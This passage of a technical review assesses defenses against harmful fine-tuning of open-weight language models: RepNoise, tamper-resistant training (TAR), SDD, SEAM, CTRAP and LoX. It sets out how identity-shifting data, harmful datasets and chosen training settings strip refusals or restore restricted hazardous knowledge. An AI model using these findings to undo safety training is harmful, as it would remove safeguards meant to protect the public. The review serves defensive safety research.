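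The two examples in a pair share the same question, so the stability term would train the model to use the question's words while the noise and ascent terms trained it to scramble them. RepNoise therefore masks the shared tokens (the word pieces that a model reads), so that the noise and ascent terms act only on the harmful answer. The model can still understand a harmful question and answer it safely. Removing the mask raised the harmfulness score after one strong attack from 0.12 to 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1.

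### Results on harmful data

In the main experiments, Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7b-chat using 10,000 pairs based on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions and answers. They then attacked the model with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. A classifier scored each answer by how likely it was to be harmful. The undefended model's average score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the attack. With RepNoise, the average never exceeded 0.13. In the attack with the most data and the highest learning rate, RepNoise prevented about 90% of the safety loss.

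In those runs, the defender trained on the same examples that the attacker later used. The defense also held when Rosati and colleagues left whole categories of harm, such as violence or privacy violations, out of the defender's training data. But it failed when the harmful questions came from a different collection. The score was 0.74 after an attack with 100 examples built from the test questions of Qi, Zeng and colleagues, and 0.06 after the same attack with BeaverTails examples. If RepNoise fails after a modest change in the source of the harmful questions, there is little reason to expect it to protect against fine-tuning on Alpaca.

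Stronger attacks also defeat RepNoise. In their paper on BECON, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a RepNoise model on purely harmful data. It gave harmful answers to about 16% of test requests after 20 passes through the data and 56% after 100. Doubling the learning rate from 5×10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ raised the share of harmful answers from 10% to 55%. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) describes a similar test with a wide search over training settings. Retraining recovered as much accuracy from a RepNoise model as from the original, which suggests that the information was still in the model.

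Even so, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) lists RepNoise as one of only two published methods with public models that offer some resistance to harmful fine-tuning. The other is TAR, a form of tamper-resistant training.

### The identity-shifting and Alpaca runs

In an appendix, Rosati and colleagues repeated two experiments by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, one using the ten identity-shifting ("obedient agent") conversations and the other using 52,002 examples from Alpaca. The table gives the average harmfulness grade before and after fine-tuning, on the same GPT-4 scale from 1 to 5.

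| Fine-tuning data | Undefended model | RepNoise model | Share of erosion prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-shifting | 1.02 → 4.2 | 1.03 → 3.4 | 25% |
| Alpaca | 1.02 → 1.68 | 1.16 → 2.13 | −47% |

On identity-shifting data, the undefended model's grade rose by 3.18 points and the defended model's by 2.37, so RepNoise prevented about a quarter of the safety loss. The defended model's grade still went from 1.03 to 3.4, which is very bad. On Alpaca, the undefended model's grade rose by 0.66 points and the defended model's by 0.97, so the defended model lost about 50% more safety.

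Rosati and colleagues nevertheless say in their main text that RepNoise can mitigate both attacks, and elsewhere state in bold that it defends against them. A few lines later, they acknowledge that the defended model was "slightly more susceptible" to Alpaca, and add that 2.13 is still far from a large increase in harmfulness. That fairly describes the final grade, but RepNoise did worse on Alpaca than no defense, so it did not defend against that attack.

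The identity-shifting result shows that RepNoise can help somewhat when the fine-tuning data contains no harmful answers. But it doesn't show that RepNoise works on benign data either, because Qi and colleagues wrote those conversations as an attack to weaken safety.

### Other runs with harmless data

Rosati and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on five tasks that turn ordinary text, such as restaurant descriptions and weather reports, into structured data. The undefended model's harmfulness score stayed between 0.03 and 0.06, so there was no safety loss to prevent. The RepNoise model's harmfulness score was 0.02 or less after fine-tuning on four of the tasks and 0.16 after the restaurant task.

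Rosati and colleagues then attacked each of these models with 1,000 harmful examples. RepNoise mostly resisted the attacks, but after training on CACAPO, a set of news and other reports in Dutch and English, the attack raised its score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without the harmless training. They think this suggests that harmless fine-tuning could undo the defense, in which case an ordinary user might weaken it without seeing any harmful behavior at first.

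Independent tests of RepNoise at a poison ratio of zero show little about whether it helps against benign data because, as in most such tests of Vaccine and Booster, the harmful score was already low with plain safety training. In the Booster experiments by Huang and colleagues, the harmful score after fine-tuning on clean SST2 was 1.2% with RepNoise and 1.3% with plain safety training. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025), which used Llama3-8B and GSM8K, the scores were 2.7% and 2.2%.

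RepNoise did poorly in both papers once harmful examples were added. At a poison ratio of 0.1, it scored 32.1% against 33.7% for plain training on SST2, and 29.9% against 16.2% on GSM8K. The starting model may partly explain this. Huang and colleagues started with a pretrained Llama2-7B, while Rosati and colleagues got their main results with a chat model that Meta had already trained for safety. When they applied RepNoise to the pretrained version, it gave almost no lasting protection.

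Hossain and colleagues did not include RepNoise among the seven defenses they re-implemented for TamperBench, though they did include contrastive representation learning, which also changes a model's internal representations. The Alpaca run is therefore the main evidence on how RepNoise handles benign data.

### How the design could explain the Alpaca result

RepNoise targets the content of harmful answers, but benign data may weaken safety by disturbing the model's choice between refusing and complying. The mask deliberately excludes the question from the noise and ascent terms, so only the stability term trains this choice. That term is ordinary supervised training on safe answers, and Rosati and colleagues found that extra training of this kind, tested as a separate defense, gave no resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

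This account can also explain why RepNoise helped on identity-shifting data. Fine-tuning on that data makes the model comply with most requests, so the average grade depends heavily on how harmful its answers are, and scrambled representations could make them less harmful. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model still refuses most requests, so the grade depends mainly on how often it refuses, and RepNoise does little to preserve refusals.

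But it doesn't explain why the defended model did worse than the undefended one. RepNoise would have to make refusals more fragile to cause that, and there is only slight evidence that it does. On 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a set of questions for testing excessive refusal, full refusals fell from 86% to 82% with RepNoise. Partial refusals, which can combine instructions with an ethical warning, rose from 5% to 14%. Full compliance also fell, from 8% to 5%, so the model was not less safe by every measure.

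Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that refusing and producing harmful text are separate in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They estimated how much each weight contributes to harmful answers, then set to zero those that matter for harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks. Zeroing about 0.001% of the weights or less sharply reduced harmful output, even when they also disabled the model's refusals. Damaging the weights behind refusal left the model's ability to write harmful text intact.

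But the same work also suggests that a defense aimed at harmful content could help with benign data. With those weights removed, the models produced much less harmful output even when they could not refuse. Benign fine-tuning should therefore do less damage to such a model if it only weakens refusals and doesn't restore the ability to write harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored that ability.

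RepNoise may not have given this kind of protection on Alpaca because it removes little of the information about harmfulness from the model's activations. Rosati and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from those activations whether an answer was harmful. With the settings from the main experiments, RepNoise lowered the probes' average accuracy by only 0.003. The model may have been slow to relearn harmful content from harmful examples but still able to produce it once training on Alpaca had weakened its refusals.

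### Settings, chance and the starting score

The Alpaca result may also have little to do with the design. Rosati and colleagues report α = 2 and β = 4 for the appendix runs, but α = 1 and β = 0.001 for the main BeaverTails experiments. β multiplies the ascent term in their formula but the noise term in their written algorithm, so it's unclear which term was weighted 4,000 times more heavily than in the main experiments.

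The change greatly weakens the defense on harmful data. After the strong attack that left the main version at 0.12, a version with β = 4 scored 0.65, against 0.73 with no defense. If it started at 0.05 like the others, it prevented only about 12% of the erosion. The 90% from the main experiments and the −47% on Alpaca therefore come from quite different versions of the defense, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the data alone. Rosati and colleagues don't report an Alpaca run with the main settings.

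The difference between the defended and undefended models could also be due to chance. Rosati and colleagues give one result per condition, with no error bars, and RepNoise has failed on harmful data when rerun with other random seeds. The rise in harmfulness when an undefended model is fine-tuned on Alpaca is also small and varies between experiments. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that the same chat model's harmfulness score rose from 1.18 to 1.38 after fine-tuning on Alpaca, with a margin of about 0.15 on each figure. That rise is less than a third of the 0.66 points that Rosati and colleagues measured. The defended and undefended rises in their experiment differ by 0.31 points, so a modest change in either could erase or reverse the difference.

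The higher starting grade explains some of the final gap but not the faster loss of safety. Before Alpaca, the RepNoise model was already 0.14 points worse than the undefended one, about a third of the 0.45-point gap afterwards. The share prevented is still negative after subtracting the starting grades. A higher start could mean that the defense had already weakened some refusals, making them easier to lose. However, the RepNoise model's grade before the identity-shifting run was 1.03, almost the same as the undefended model's, so the extra 0.13 points before Alpaca may come from a different prompt format or from noise in the grading.

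## Does tamper-resistant training survive ordinary fine-tuning?

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates up to 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning during safety training, compared with one in Booster, and trains the model to stay safe after them. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues designed TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) for models with public weights, mainly to restrict knowledge that could help someone build weapons. In their test, the restriction remained after fine-tuning on economics text. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on harmless biology text, the restricted knowledge largely came back. Neither test measured whether the model still refused harmful requests.

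Some newer defenses make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. This damage can't help ordinary users, who need the model to keep working, but one of these defenses, SEAM, may protect them in another way.

### How TAR works

In the first of TAR's two stages, the developer adds an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to resist fine-tuning. To restrict hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues use Random Mapping, a method close to RepNoise. It assigns a fixed random vector to each token of hazardous text and trains the model's hidden states to line up with those vectors. Training on harmless text, called the retain set, preserves the model's other abilities. To preserve refusals, they start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety.

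The second stage repeats the following steps, 750 times for knowledge and 100 times for refusals:

1. Take the current weights and fine-tune them for 64 steps, as an adversary would.
2. At several points along that run, measure how unsafe the attacked model has become.
3. Compute the gradient that would make the attacked model safer, and apply it to the weights from before the attack. Add a second gradient that preserves ordinary abilities.
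4. Discard the attacked weights.

The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}})\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack from the set 𝒜_train, and the two λs set the balance between the terms. The tamper-resistance loss L_TR is low when the attacked model is still safe on text that the attack did not use. The retain loss is

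$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x)+\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2\right]$$

where L_LM is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text, h gives the model's hidden states, and θ₀ stands for the weights at the end of the first stage.

In step 3, Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, which lets them use the gradient at the attacked weights to approximate the gradient with respect to the original weights. Computing the exact gradient would require tracing how a change in the original weights alters all 64 steps of the attack.

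To restrict knowledge, they choose L_TR to maximize entropy, which is highest when the attacked model considers every possible next token equally likely. To preserve refusals, they use the DPO loss, which is low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. They chose these losses because, in their experiments, maximizing the adversary's own loss raised it for only the first few steps of an attack, after which it fell quickly.

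TAR's objective does not require the simulated attacks to use harmful data, so it could train a model against ordinary fine-tuning directly. For chemical security and cybersecurity, some of the simulated attacks used only the retain set. For biosecurity, every attack that included harmless text went on to hazardous text, so the biosecurity model, which most of the outside evidence is about, was never trained against a purely harmless run.

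### Knowledge and refusals are separate tests

Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge related to weapons but not dangerous in itself, and random guessing scores 25%. On biosecurity, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% without a defense and 28.1% with TAR. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, compared with 61.6% for a model with only Random Mapping.

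WMDP accuracy measures a model's hazardous knowledge, not whether it refuses harmful requests. If accuracy stays low after fine-tuning, the model may still have lost its refusals. For example, it could help with a fraud scheme even if it can't answer questions about virology.

The results for the refusal version are much weaker. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned models on 541 harmful conversations under five settings, then tested them with jailbreak prompts from HarmBench. The average attack success rate rose from 14.7% to 72.5% for the undefended model and from 31.4% to 63.9% for the TAR model. By the share measure, TAR prevented 44% of the erosion, but that figure overstates the benefit because the TAR model was already more than twice as compliant before the attack and finished only 8.6 points below the undefended one. Its score for conversation quality also fell, from 8.1 to 6.3 out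 of 10.

Benign fine-tuning may have contributed to the high starting rate. Tamirisa and colleagues trained the refusal model for 100 additional steps on Magpie-Align, an ordinary instruction dataset, to make it more helpful. They don't report the success rate without those steps, so the effect of the steps on refusals is unknown. They ran a dedicated test on benign data only for the knowledge version.

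### Fine-tuning on economics text

For that test, they fine-tuned two TAR models on economics text, making two passes through the data at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁶. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

| TAR model | Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | Economics (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 28.1% → 30.1% | 59.7% → 64.7% |
| Chemical security | 28.4% → 27.5% | 58.6% → 62.8% |

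Both models got better at economics, and neither recovered much hazardous knowledge. This is encouraging for users whose data is far from the restricted subject. But it doesn't show that TAR's second stage kept that recovery low, because there is no matching run on a model with Random Mapping alone, which might have held up just as well.

The learning rate was also only a tenth of the lowest rate in the simulated biosecurity attacks. Economics scores rose, so the training had some effect, but part of the gain could be recovery from damage that TAR had done. Accuracy on general subjects outside biology had dropped from 67.3% to 54.7% when Tamirisa and colleagues applied the biosecurity safeguard.

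### Fine-tuning on biology text

Qi and colleagues first repeated three of the published harmful attacks on the biosecurity model, five times each, with the training examples in a different order each time. The results varied widely. The published figures fell within the range, but the most successful run of each attack brought WMDP accuracy above 60%, close to the original model's level. Tamirisa and colleagues later traced the problem to a software library that had overridden their random seeds, so their first tests had reused orderings from training. They now report averages over three seeds and find that resistance is consistent for 500 steps but varies after that.

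Replacing TAR's own training code with a standard trainer from Hugging Face, whose software is widely used for fine-tuning, made the attacks more reliable. Qi and colleagues also found that TAR's resistance depended partly on unstable training. Under some settings, the first few steps produced very large gradients, which seem to have disrupted the weights and ruined the run. A smoother training schedule prevented this, and the attacks then recovered the knowledge consistently. Ordinary users often choose smooth schedules too, because they make training work better.

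The run most relevant to benign fine-tuning used only biology passages from the retain set, which TAR's training is supposed to leave unaffected. After 1,000 steps, the model had largely recovered its accuracy on the biosecurity questions, with both the original code and the standard trainer. Qi and colleagues conclude that the model had never lost the hazardous knowledge, since harmless passages could not have taught it.

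There are several possible reasons why biology text undid the restriction and economics text didn't. One is that the retain set is close to the restricted subject. Tamirisa and colleagues took biology-related text from the Pile, a large collection of training text, and had a language model label each passage as cellular biology or not. The 7,558 passages it labeled as cellular biology went into the set to forget, and the other 42,426 went into the retain set. The model is bound to have mislabeled some passages, so a little of the restricted subject may have ended up in the retain set.

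TAR also seems to block biology in general, not just the hazardous part. When Qi and colleagues asked the model "What is microbiology?", it produced a string of unrelated word fragments. They also put 100 harmless biology questions to the original and defended models and measured the answers' perplexity, which is higher when GPT-2, an older language model, assigns the text a lower probability. Perplexity was 3.8 for the original model and 16.4 for the defended one. Training on biology passages, unlike training on economics text, would teach the model to write sensibly about biology again, and access to the hazardous part could return too.

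The biology run also used the smoother schedule and ten times the learning rate of the economics run, so the two tests can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the training settings. A run on economics text at the higher rate would help separate them.

Contamination of the retain set is a less likely explanation. In the first public version of the biosecurity model, the retain set's instruction data included a lot of material that TAR was supposed to make the model forget. That version scored near chance in the standard WMDP format but above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in a chat format. Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the data and retrained the model, which removed the weakness. The biology run used the retrained model and took its passages from the Pile, not from the contaminated instruction data.

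A company could therefore undo the restriction by accident if it fine-tuned the model on harmless biology documents. Including such fine-tuning in the simulated attacks might prevent this. When Tamirisa and colleagues added attacks that combine harmless and hazardous text, accuracy after similar attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. But they warn that the fine-tuned model may perform poorly if some restricted material gets into a benign dataset, which would still be a risk for users who work on subjects close to a restricted one.

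### TAR's effect on refusals and ability

Qi and colleagues also tested both versions of the biosecurity model before any further fine-tuning. HEx-PHI is the set of 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama, and SORRY-Bench is a similar set of 450. For each test, the table gives the better result from two slightly different prompt formats.

| Test | Original model | TAR, first version | TAR, cleaned version |
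|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI, harmfulness rate | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |
| SORRY-Bench, harmfulness rate | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| GSM8K, math problems | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |

On HEx-PHI, even the cleaned version complied with more than four times as many requests as the original model. The rise of 14.5 percentage points is about as large as the one that fine-tuning on Alpaca caused in Llama-2-7b-Chat in 2023. Qi and colleagues suggest that in both cases further training made the model forget its refusals. TAR's objective for the knowledge version supports this explanation because, like the objective in benign fine-tuning, it has no term that directly rewards refusing harmful requests.

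The loss of utility is severe. The model often produced nonsense on math and reasoning problems, which explains its near-zero scores. MMLU scores don't show most of this damage because the test only requires the model to rank four answer letters, and Tamirisa and colleagues relied on MMLU to measure general ability in the knowledge version.

### RepNoise under the same checks

Qi and colleagues also re-evaluated RepNoise, using the model that Rosati and colleagues released. When they shuffled the training examples, the worst of five harmful fine-tuning runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one at two of the three learning rates. With the standard trainer, the defended model was as vulnerable as the undefended one. They also found that 75.3% of the original test questions appeared in the training data. They repeated the attacks with no overlap and again found no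 significant difference between the models.

They then fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 of the Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected for their similarity to harmful ones. After 25 passes, the model had largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. The same happened with 100 identity-shifting examples.

The released model's name lists the weight β as 0.001, the value used in the main experiments, so RepNoise can fail on benign data with its main settings too. Unusual settings are therefore a less convincing explanation for its poor result on Alpaca. However, this test made 25 passes through examples chosen for the damage they do, which is much harsher than the fine-tuning most ordinary users would do.

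### Defenses that make harmful training damage the model

TAR and RepNoise are designed to prevent an attacker from recovering harmful abilities. Self-destructive defenses allow fine-tuning but are designed so that training on harmful data ruins the model, leaving the attacker with one that can't write anything useful. Three recent methods do this in different ways.

Self-degraded defense (SDD) is the simplest method. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) paired about 8,000 harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions. For example, a request for help with bullying might be paired with a short biography of a novelist. They replaced any answer that was too close in meaning to its request, then trained the model on the pairs with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

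To explain the trigger, they describe harmful fine-tuning as a contest between the attacker's harmful answer y_c and the model's original answer y_o to the same request x. The attacker raises

$$p(y_c \succ y_o \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_o)}}$$

where r scores how well an answer fits the training goal. Raising this probability pushes the original answer down. In a normal safety-trained model the original answer is a refusal, so the attacker loses only refusals. In an SDD model it is a piece of good general writing, so the attack should make good writing less likely.

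The argument covers only the answers to harmful requests, but Chen and colleagues need the damage to spread to all other answers, and their theorem proves only that this happens under some conditions. Their experiments are more persuasive. After harmful fine-tuning, the MMLU accuracy of an SDD-trained Llama-2 chat model fell from 47.0% to 29.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, its harmfulness rate was 0%, compared with 80.0% for the undefended model.

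SEAM sets the trap in the gradients. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, compute the gradient g_a of the loss on harmful data and the gradient g_b of the loss on benign data, then train the model so that the two point in opposite directions:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}+\beta\cos(g_a,g_b)$$

The first term makes harmful answers less likely, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. The second trains the model to refuse harmful requests. The third term sets the trap. If an attacker takes a small step of size η to reduce the harmful loss, the benign loss ℓ_b changes by approximately

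$$\ell_b(\theta-\eta g_a)-\ell_b(\theta)\approx-\eta\,g_a\cdot g_b$$

When the gradients point in opposite directions, g_a·g_b is negative, so the benign loss goes up and general ability gets worse. Computing the gradient of the cosine exactly would require second derivatives, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from how each gradient changes when they shift the weights slightly.

In another experiment, SEAM was trained on half of the harm categories in BeaverTails and attacked with the other half. At the highest learning rate, the model's harmfulness score was 0.0%, but its average score on general tests fell from 50.9% to 26.6%. The undefended model scored 77.5% for harmfulness and 48.9% on the general tests.

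The collapse trap (CTRAP) resembles Booster, since it simulates one harmful step during safety training. But where Booster penalizes what the model would learn from that step, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, train the model to break down after it:

$$\min_\theta\ \ell(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{alignment}})+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla\ell(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}});\ \mathcal{D}_{\text{general}}\big)$$

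The first term is ordinary safety training. The collapse loss is low when the model predicts one fixed token, such as "error", regardless of the preceding text. Minimizing the sum gives a model that works normally but only repeats that token after one step of harmful fine-tuning. Each further harmful step is supposed to make the collapse worse.

### Whether the traps act on benign data

All three research teams want the trap to stay inactive during benign fine-tuning, so that a customer who trains on math problems doesn't get a broken model. But benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals while the trap is inactive, and an attacker wants a model that has lost its refusals but kept its general ability. Collapse therefore can't protect ordinary users from this loss, and any protection has to come from some other effect of the same training.

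The table shows some of the measurements before and after benign fine-tuning.

| Defense | Benign data | Measure | Defended model | Undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDD | ShareGPT conversations | MMLU accuracy | 47.0% → 49.1% | no figure after fine-tuning |
| SEAM | Alpaca | Harmfulness score | 3.8% → 4.0% | 5.0% → 5.0% |
| SEAM | OR-Bench | Unsafe requests refused | 100% → 98% | 100% → 90% |

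After benign fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues measured only how much ability their SDD model retained, using MMLU and a science test called OpenBookQA. They write in their introduction that benign data can accidentally undermine safety, but they don't test whether this happens to their model.

Benign fine-tuning might undo SDD's protection. SDD trains the model to give irrelevant answers to harmful requests, while nearly every example in a benign instruction dataset trains it to answer the question asked. If this training carried over to harmful requests, the model would start giving relevant answers to them with its general ability intact. Chen and colleagues also made a version that explicitly refuses before giving the irrelevant answer, which might survive benign fine-tuning better. Measuring harmfulness after training on ShareGPT would test both versions.

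Yi and colleagues support their claim that CTRAP stays dormant during benign fine-tuning with a plot of losses on test data. The loss on harmful answers stays high and the collapse loss stays stable. (They describe the collapse loss as rising when the trap activates, although by their formula a collapsed model should have a low one.) The plot is good evidence that benign fine-tuning doesn't trigger the trap, but weaker evidence about safety. The loss measures how improbable certain harmful answers are, and a model can assign low probability to those answers and still write different harmful ones.

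SEAM is different, because its third term should have an effect on benign data. The same approximation works with the two gradients swapped. If a user takes a small step to reduce the benign loss, the harmful loss ℓ_a changes by

$$\ell_a(\theta-\eta g_b)-\ell_a(\theta)\approx-\eta\,g_a\cdot g_b$$

This is the same positive quantity as before, so benign fine-tuning should make harmful answers less likely. The prediction is reliable only for small weight changes and for data similar to the Alpaca examples that Wang and colleagues used to compute g_b. As with CTRAP, a higher loss on harmful answers doesn't guarantee a refusal.

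The Alpaca result can't test this prediction, because the undefended model didn't become more harmful either. SEAM's advantage appeared only when Wang and colleagues added harmful examples. At a poison ratio of 0.2, the harmfulness score reached 76.6% for the undefended model and 9.5% for SEAM, which prevented about 92% of the safety loss.

The OR-Bench result is more informative. Wang and colleagues trained both models on helpful answers to 2,000 OR-Bench requests, which sound dangerous but are harmless, and then measured refusals on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The undefended model stopped refusing 10% of those prompts and the SEAM model 2%, so SEAM prevented about 80% of the loss. If they used all 200 of XSTest's unsafe prompts, that is 20 lost refusals against 4. The SEAM model also refused fewer safe prompts than the undefended one, both before and after fine-tuning, so it wasn't refusing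 everything.

This is the best evidence among these defenses that training against harmful data can also protect against benign data, but it comes from one dataset and a single comparison. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the opposed gradients, because SEAM's training included refusals to about 4,000 harmful requests, which the undefended model didn't get. This extra refusal training alone might explain the difference. Wang and colleagues tested versions of SEAM with each term removed, but only against harmful fine-tuning.

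They also suggest why benign data can erode safety in an undefended model. In their plot of that model, the gradients from harmful and benign batches overlapped, so a step that helps with benign data might also make harmful answers more likely. In the SEAM model, the two groups lay on opposite sides. But the main plot covers one weight matrix in one layer and leaves out the direction in which the gradients vary most. Along that direction, the harmful and benign gradients differed clearly in every model, including the undefended one, so the overlap is only partial.

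The trap is also less certain to stay inactive when benign data resembles harmful data. The examples that He and colleagues selected from Alpaca may push the weights in much the same direction as harmful ones, so a self-destructive model might degrade even though the user did nothing wrong. The OR-Bench run is somewhat reassuring for SEAM, because the model's average score on general tests rose from 50.8% to 52.4% even though the requests sounded dangerous.

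## Does making safety less sensitive to weight changes protect against both kinds of data?

The defenses covered so far mostly prepare a model for harmful fine-tuning by training it on harmful examples. Low-rank extrapolation (LoX) instead needs only the model's weights from before and after safety training. It amplifies the change safety training made to the weights, which should make refusals less sensitive to later weight changes of any kind. In its main test, LoX prevented 72% to 100% of the safety loss from three benign datasets and 86% of the loss from explicitly harmful data. It did much worse on benign data with some other models.

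Whoever runs the fine-tuning can also limit how the weights move. Guo and colleagues found that training small adapters (LoRA) prevented all the safety loss from 100 benign examples in two standard chat models, but less of the loss from 5,000. They did not test harmful data, and other experiments suggest that LoRA gives little protection against it.

### How LoX works

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, started with the pretrained Llama-2-7B and trained it for safety using DPO and up to 65,600 examples from HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between pairs of answers. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a matrix of changes, ΔW, for each weight matrix in the model. Singular value decomposition splits that matrix into simple parts:

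$$\Delta W_{\text{align}} = \sum_{i} s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part responds to one pattern in a layer's input, v, and adds one pattern, u, to the output. The singular value s is the strength of the part, and the parts run from strongest to weakest. LoX keeps the whole change and adds an extra amount of the k strongest parts:

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W_{\text{align}} + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

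In the main experiments, k is 6 and α is 1.25, so the six strongest parts become 2.25 times as large and the rest stay the same. To choose k, Perin and colleagues added only the strongest parts to the pretrained weights and looked for the smallest number of parts that made the model about as safe as full safety training had. Six were enough for the model trained on 65,600 examples, and three for the others. The developer can do this before releasing the model, without further training.

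LoX is based on the hypothesis that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting these strongest parts. To test it, Perin and colleagues divided the length of the weight change along the top ten directions by the length of the whole change. Fine-tuning on GSM8K lowered this ratio from 0.387 to 0.218 in the model with the most safety data, and from 0.431 to 0.170 in the model with the least. The ASR afterwards was 15% in the first and 53% in the second, so the model whose ratio fell less also kept more of its safety. But the ratio would fall even if fine-tuning left the strongest parts intact, because changes in other directions make the whole change longer, so the drop is only weak evidence for the hypothesis.

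### Results on five datasets

Perin and colleagues compared LoX to using no defense and to mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data. GPT-4o mini graded the answers to 100 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and the ASR is the share graded 5. The last two columns assume that every model started with an ASR of 0%, the rate the paper reports after safety training.

| Fine-tuning data | ASR, no defense | ASR, LoX | ASR, safety examples | Safety examples added | Share prevented, LoX | Share prevented, safety examples |
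|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% | 0% | 2.5% | 87% | 100% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% | 4% | 2.5% | 72% | 88% |
| Identity-shifting | 84.3% | 42.3% | 14% | 10% (one example) | 50% | 83% |
| 100 explicitly harmful examples | 63% | 9% | 57% | 3% (three examples) | 86% | 10% |

LoX reduced the safety loss from harmful and benign data by roughly the same amount. Without it, training on Dolly and Alpaca eroded safety substantially, whereas most tests of Vaccine, Booster and RepNoise on benign data had little erosion to prevent. LoX also did little harm to performance on the user's task. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 37.1% to 36.5%, and helpfulness after training on Dolly rose slightly.

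Mixing in safety examples was at least as good as LoX on all three benign datasets, but it hardly helped against explicitly harmful data, where LoX did well. This may reflect a difference between the two kinds of erosion, but it may also reflect the amount of safety data. If Perin and colleagues used all of Alpaca, the 2.5% they mixed in was more than 1,000 refusals, compared with only three for the 100 harmful examples. With equal numbers of safety and harmful examples, mixing worked much better in the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A fair comparison would use the same number of safety examples per harmful example, or at least try several amounts.

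The identity-shifting average comes from three runs with very different results. The ASR with LoX was 12%, 38% and 77%, compared with 78% to 90% without it. Perin and colleagues repeated only this attack, because its results varied so much. The figures for the other datasets therefore have no error bars.

### Other models and settings

Perin and colleagues also applied LoX to a Llama model with less safety training and to two versions of the pretrained model Mistral-7B. The table shows each model's ASR after fine-tuning, without and with LoX.

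| Model | Safety training examples | GSM8K | Alpaca | Identity-shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22,500 | 47% / 13% | 69% / 56% | 69.3% / 81.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 65,600 | 11% / 0% | 32% / 9% | 84.3% / 42.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 22,500 | 12% / 10% | 80% / 77% | 48.3% / 16.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 65,600 | 22% / 10% | 69% / 66% | 36.6% / 3.3% |

On Alpaca, LoX prevented 72% of the erosion in the main Llama model, 19% in the one with less safety training, and about 4% in both Mistral models. On identity-shifting data, it increased the erosion in that less-trained Llama model but prevented 67% and 91% of it in the Mistral models. LoX protected the Mistral models better against identity-shifting attacks than against ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca, but the main Llama model showed the opposite pattern, so results from one model may not hold for another. Perin and colleagues tested explicitly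 harmful data only on the main Llama model, so the 86% in the first table is a single result.

The results also depend on the settings. With six directions, the ASR after identity-shifting was 97.6% at α = 0.5 and 93.6% at α = 0.75, both higher than with no defense. With 100 directions and α = 1, it was 7.3%. So, at least for this attack, a small push along the safety directions can be worse than no defense.

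A large push damages the model. At α = 1.5 with six directions, some answers to harmful requests were nonsense. Even at α = 1.25, the average helpfulness grade before fine-tuning fell from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale from 1 to 5. The second Mistral model produced nonsense at higher values of α, so Perin and colleagues used only 0.5 for it. This may be one reason LoX helped that model so little on Alpaca, although the first Mistral model did no better with α = 1.25.

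### The flat-region explanation

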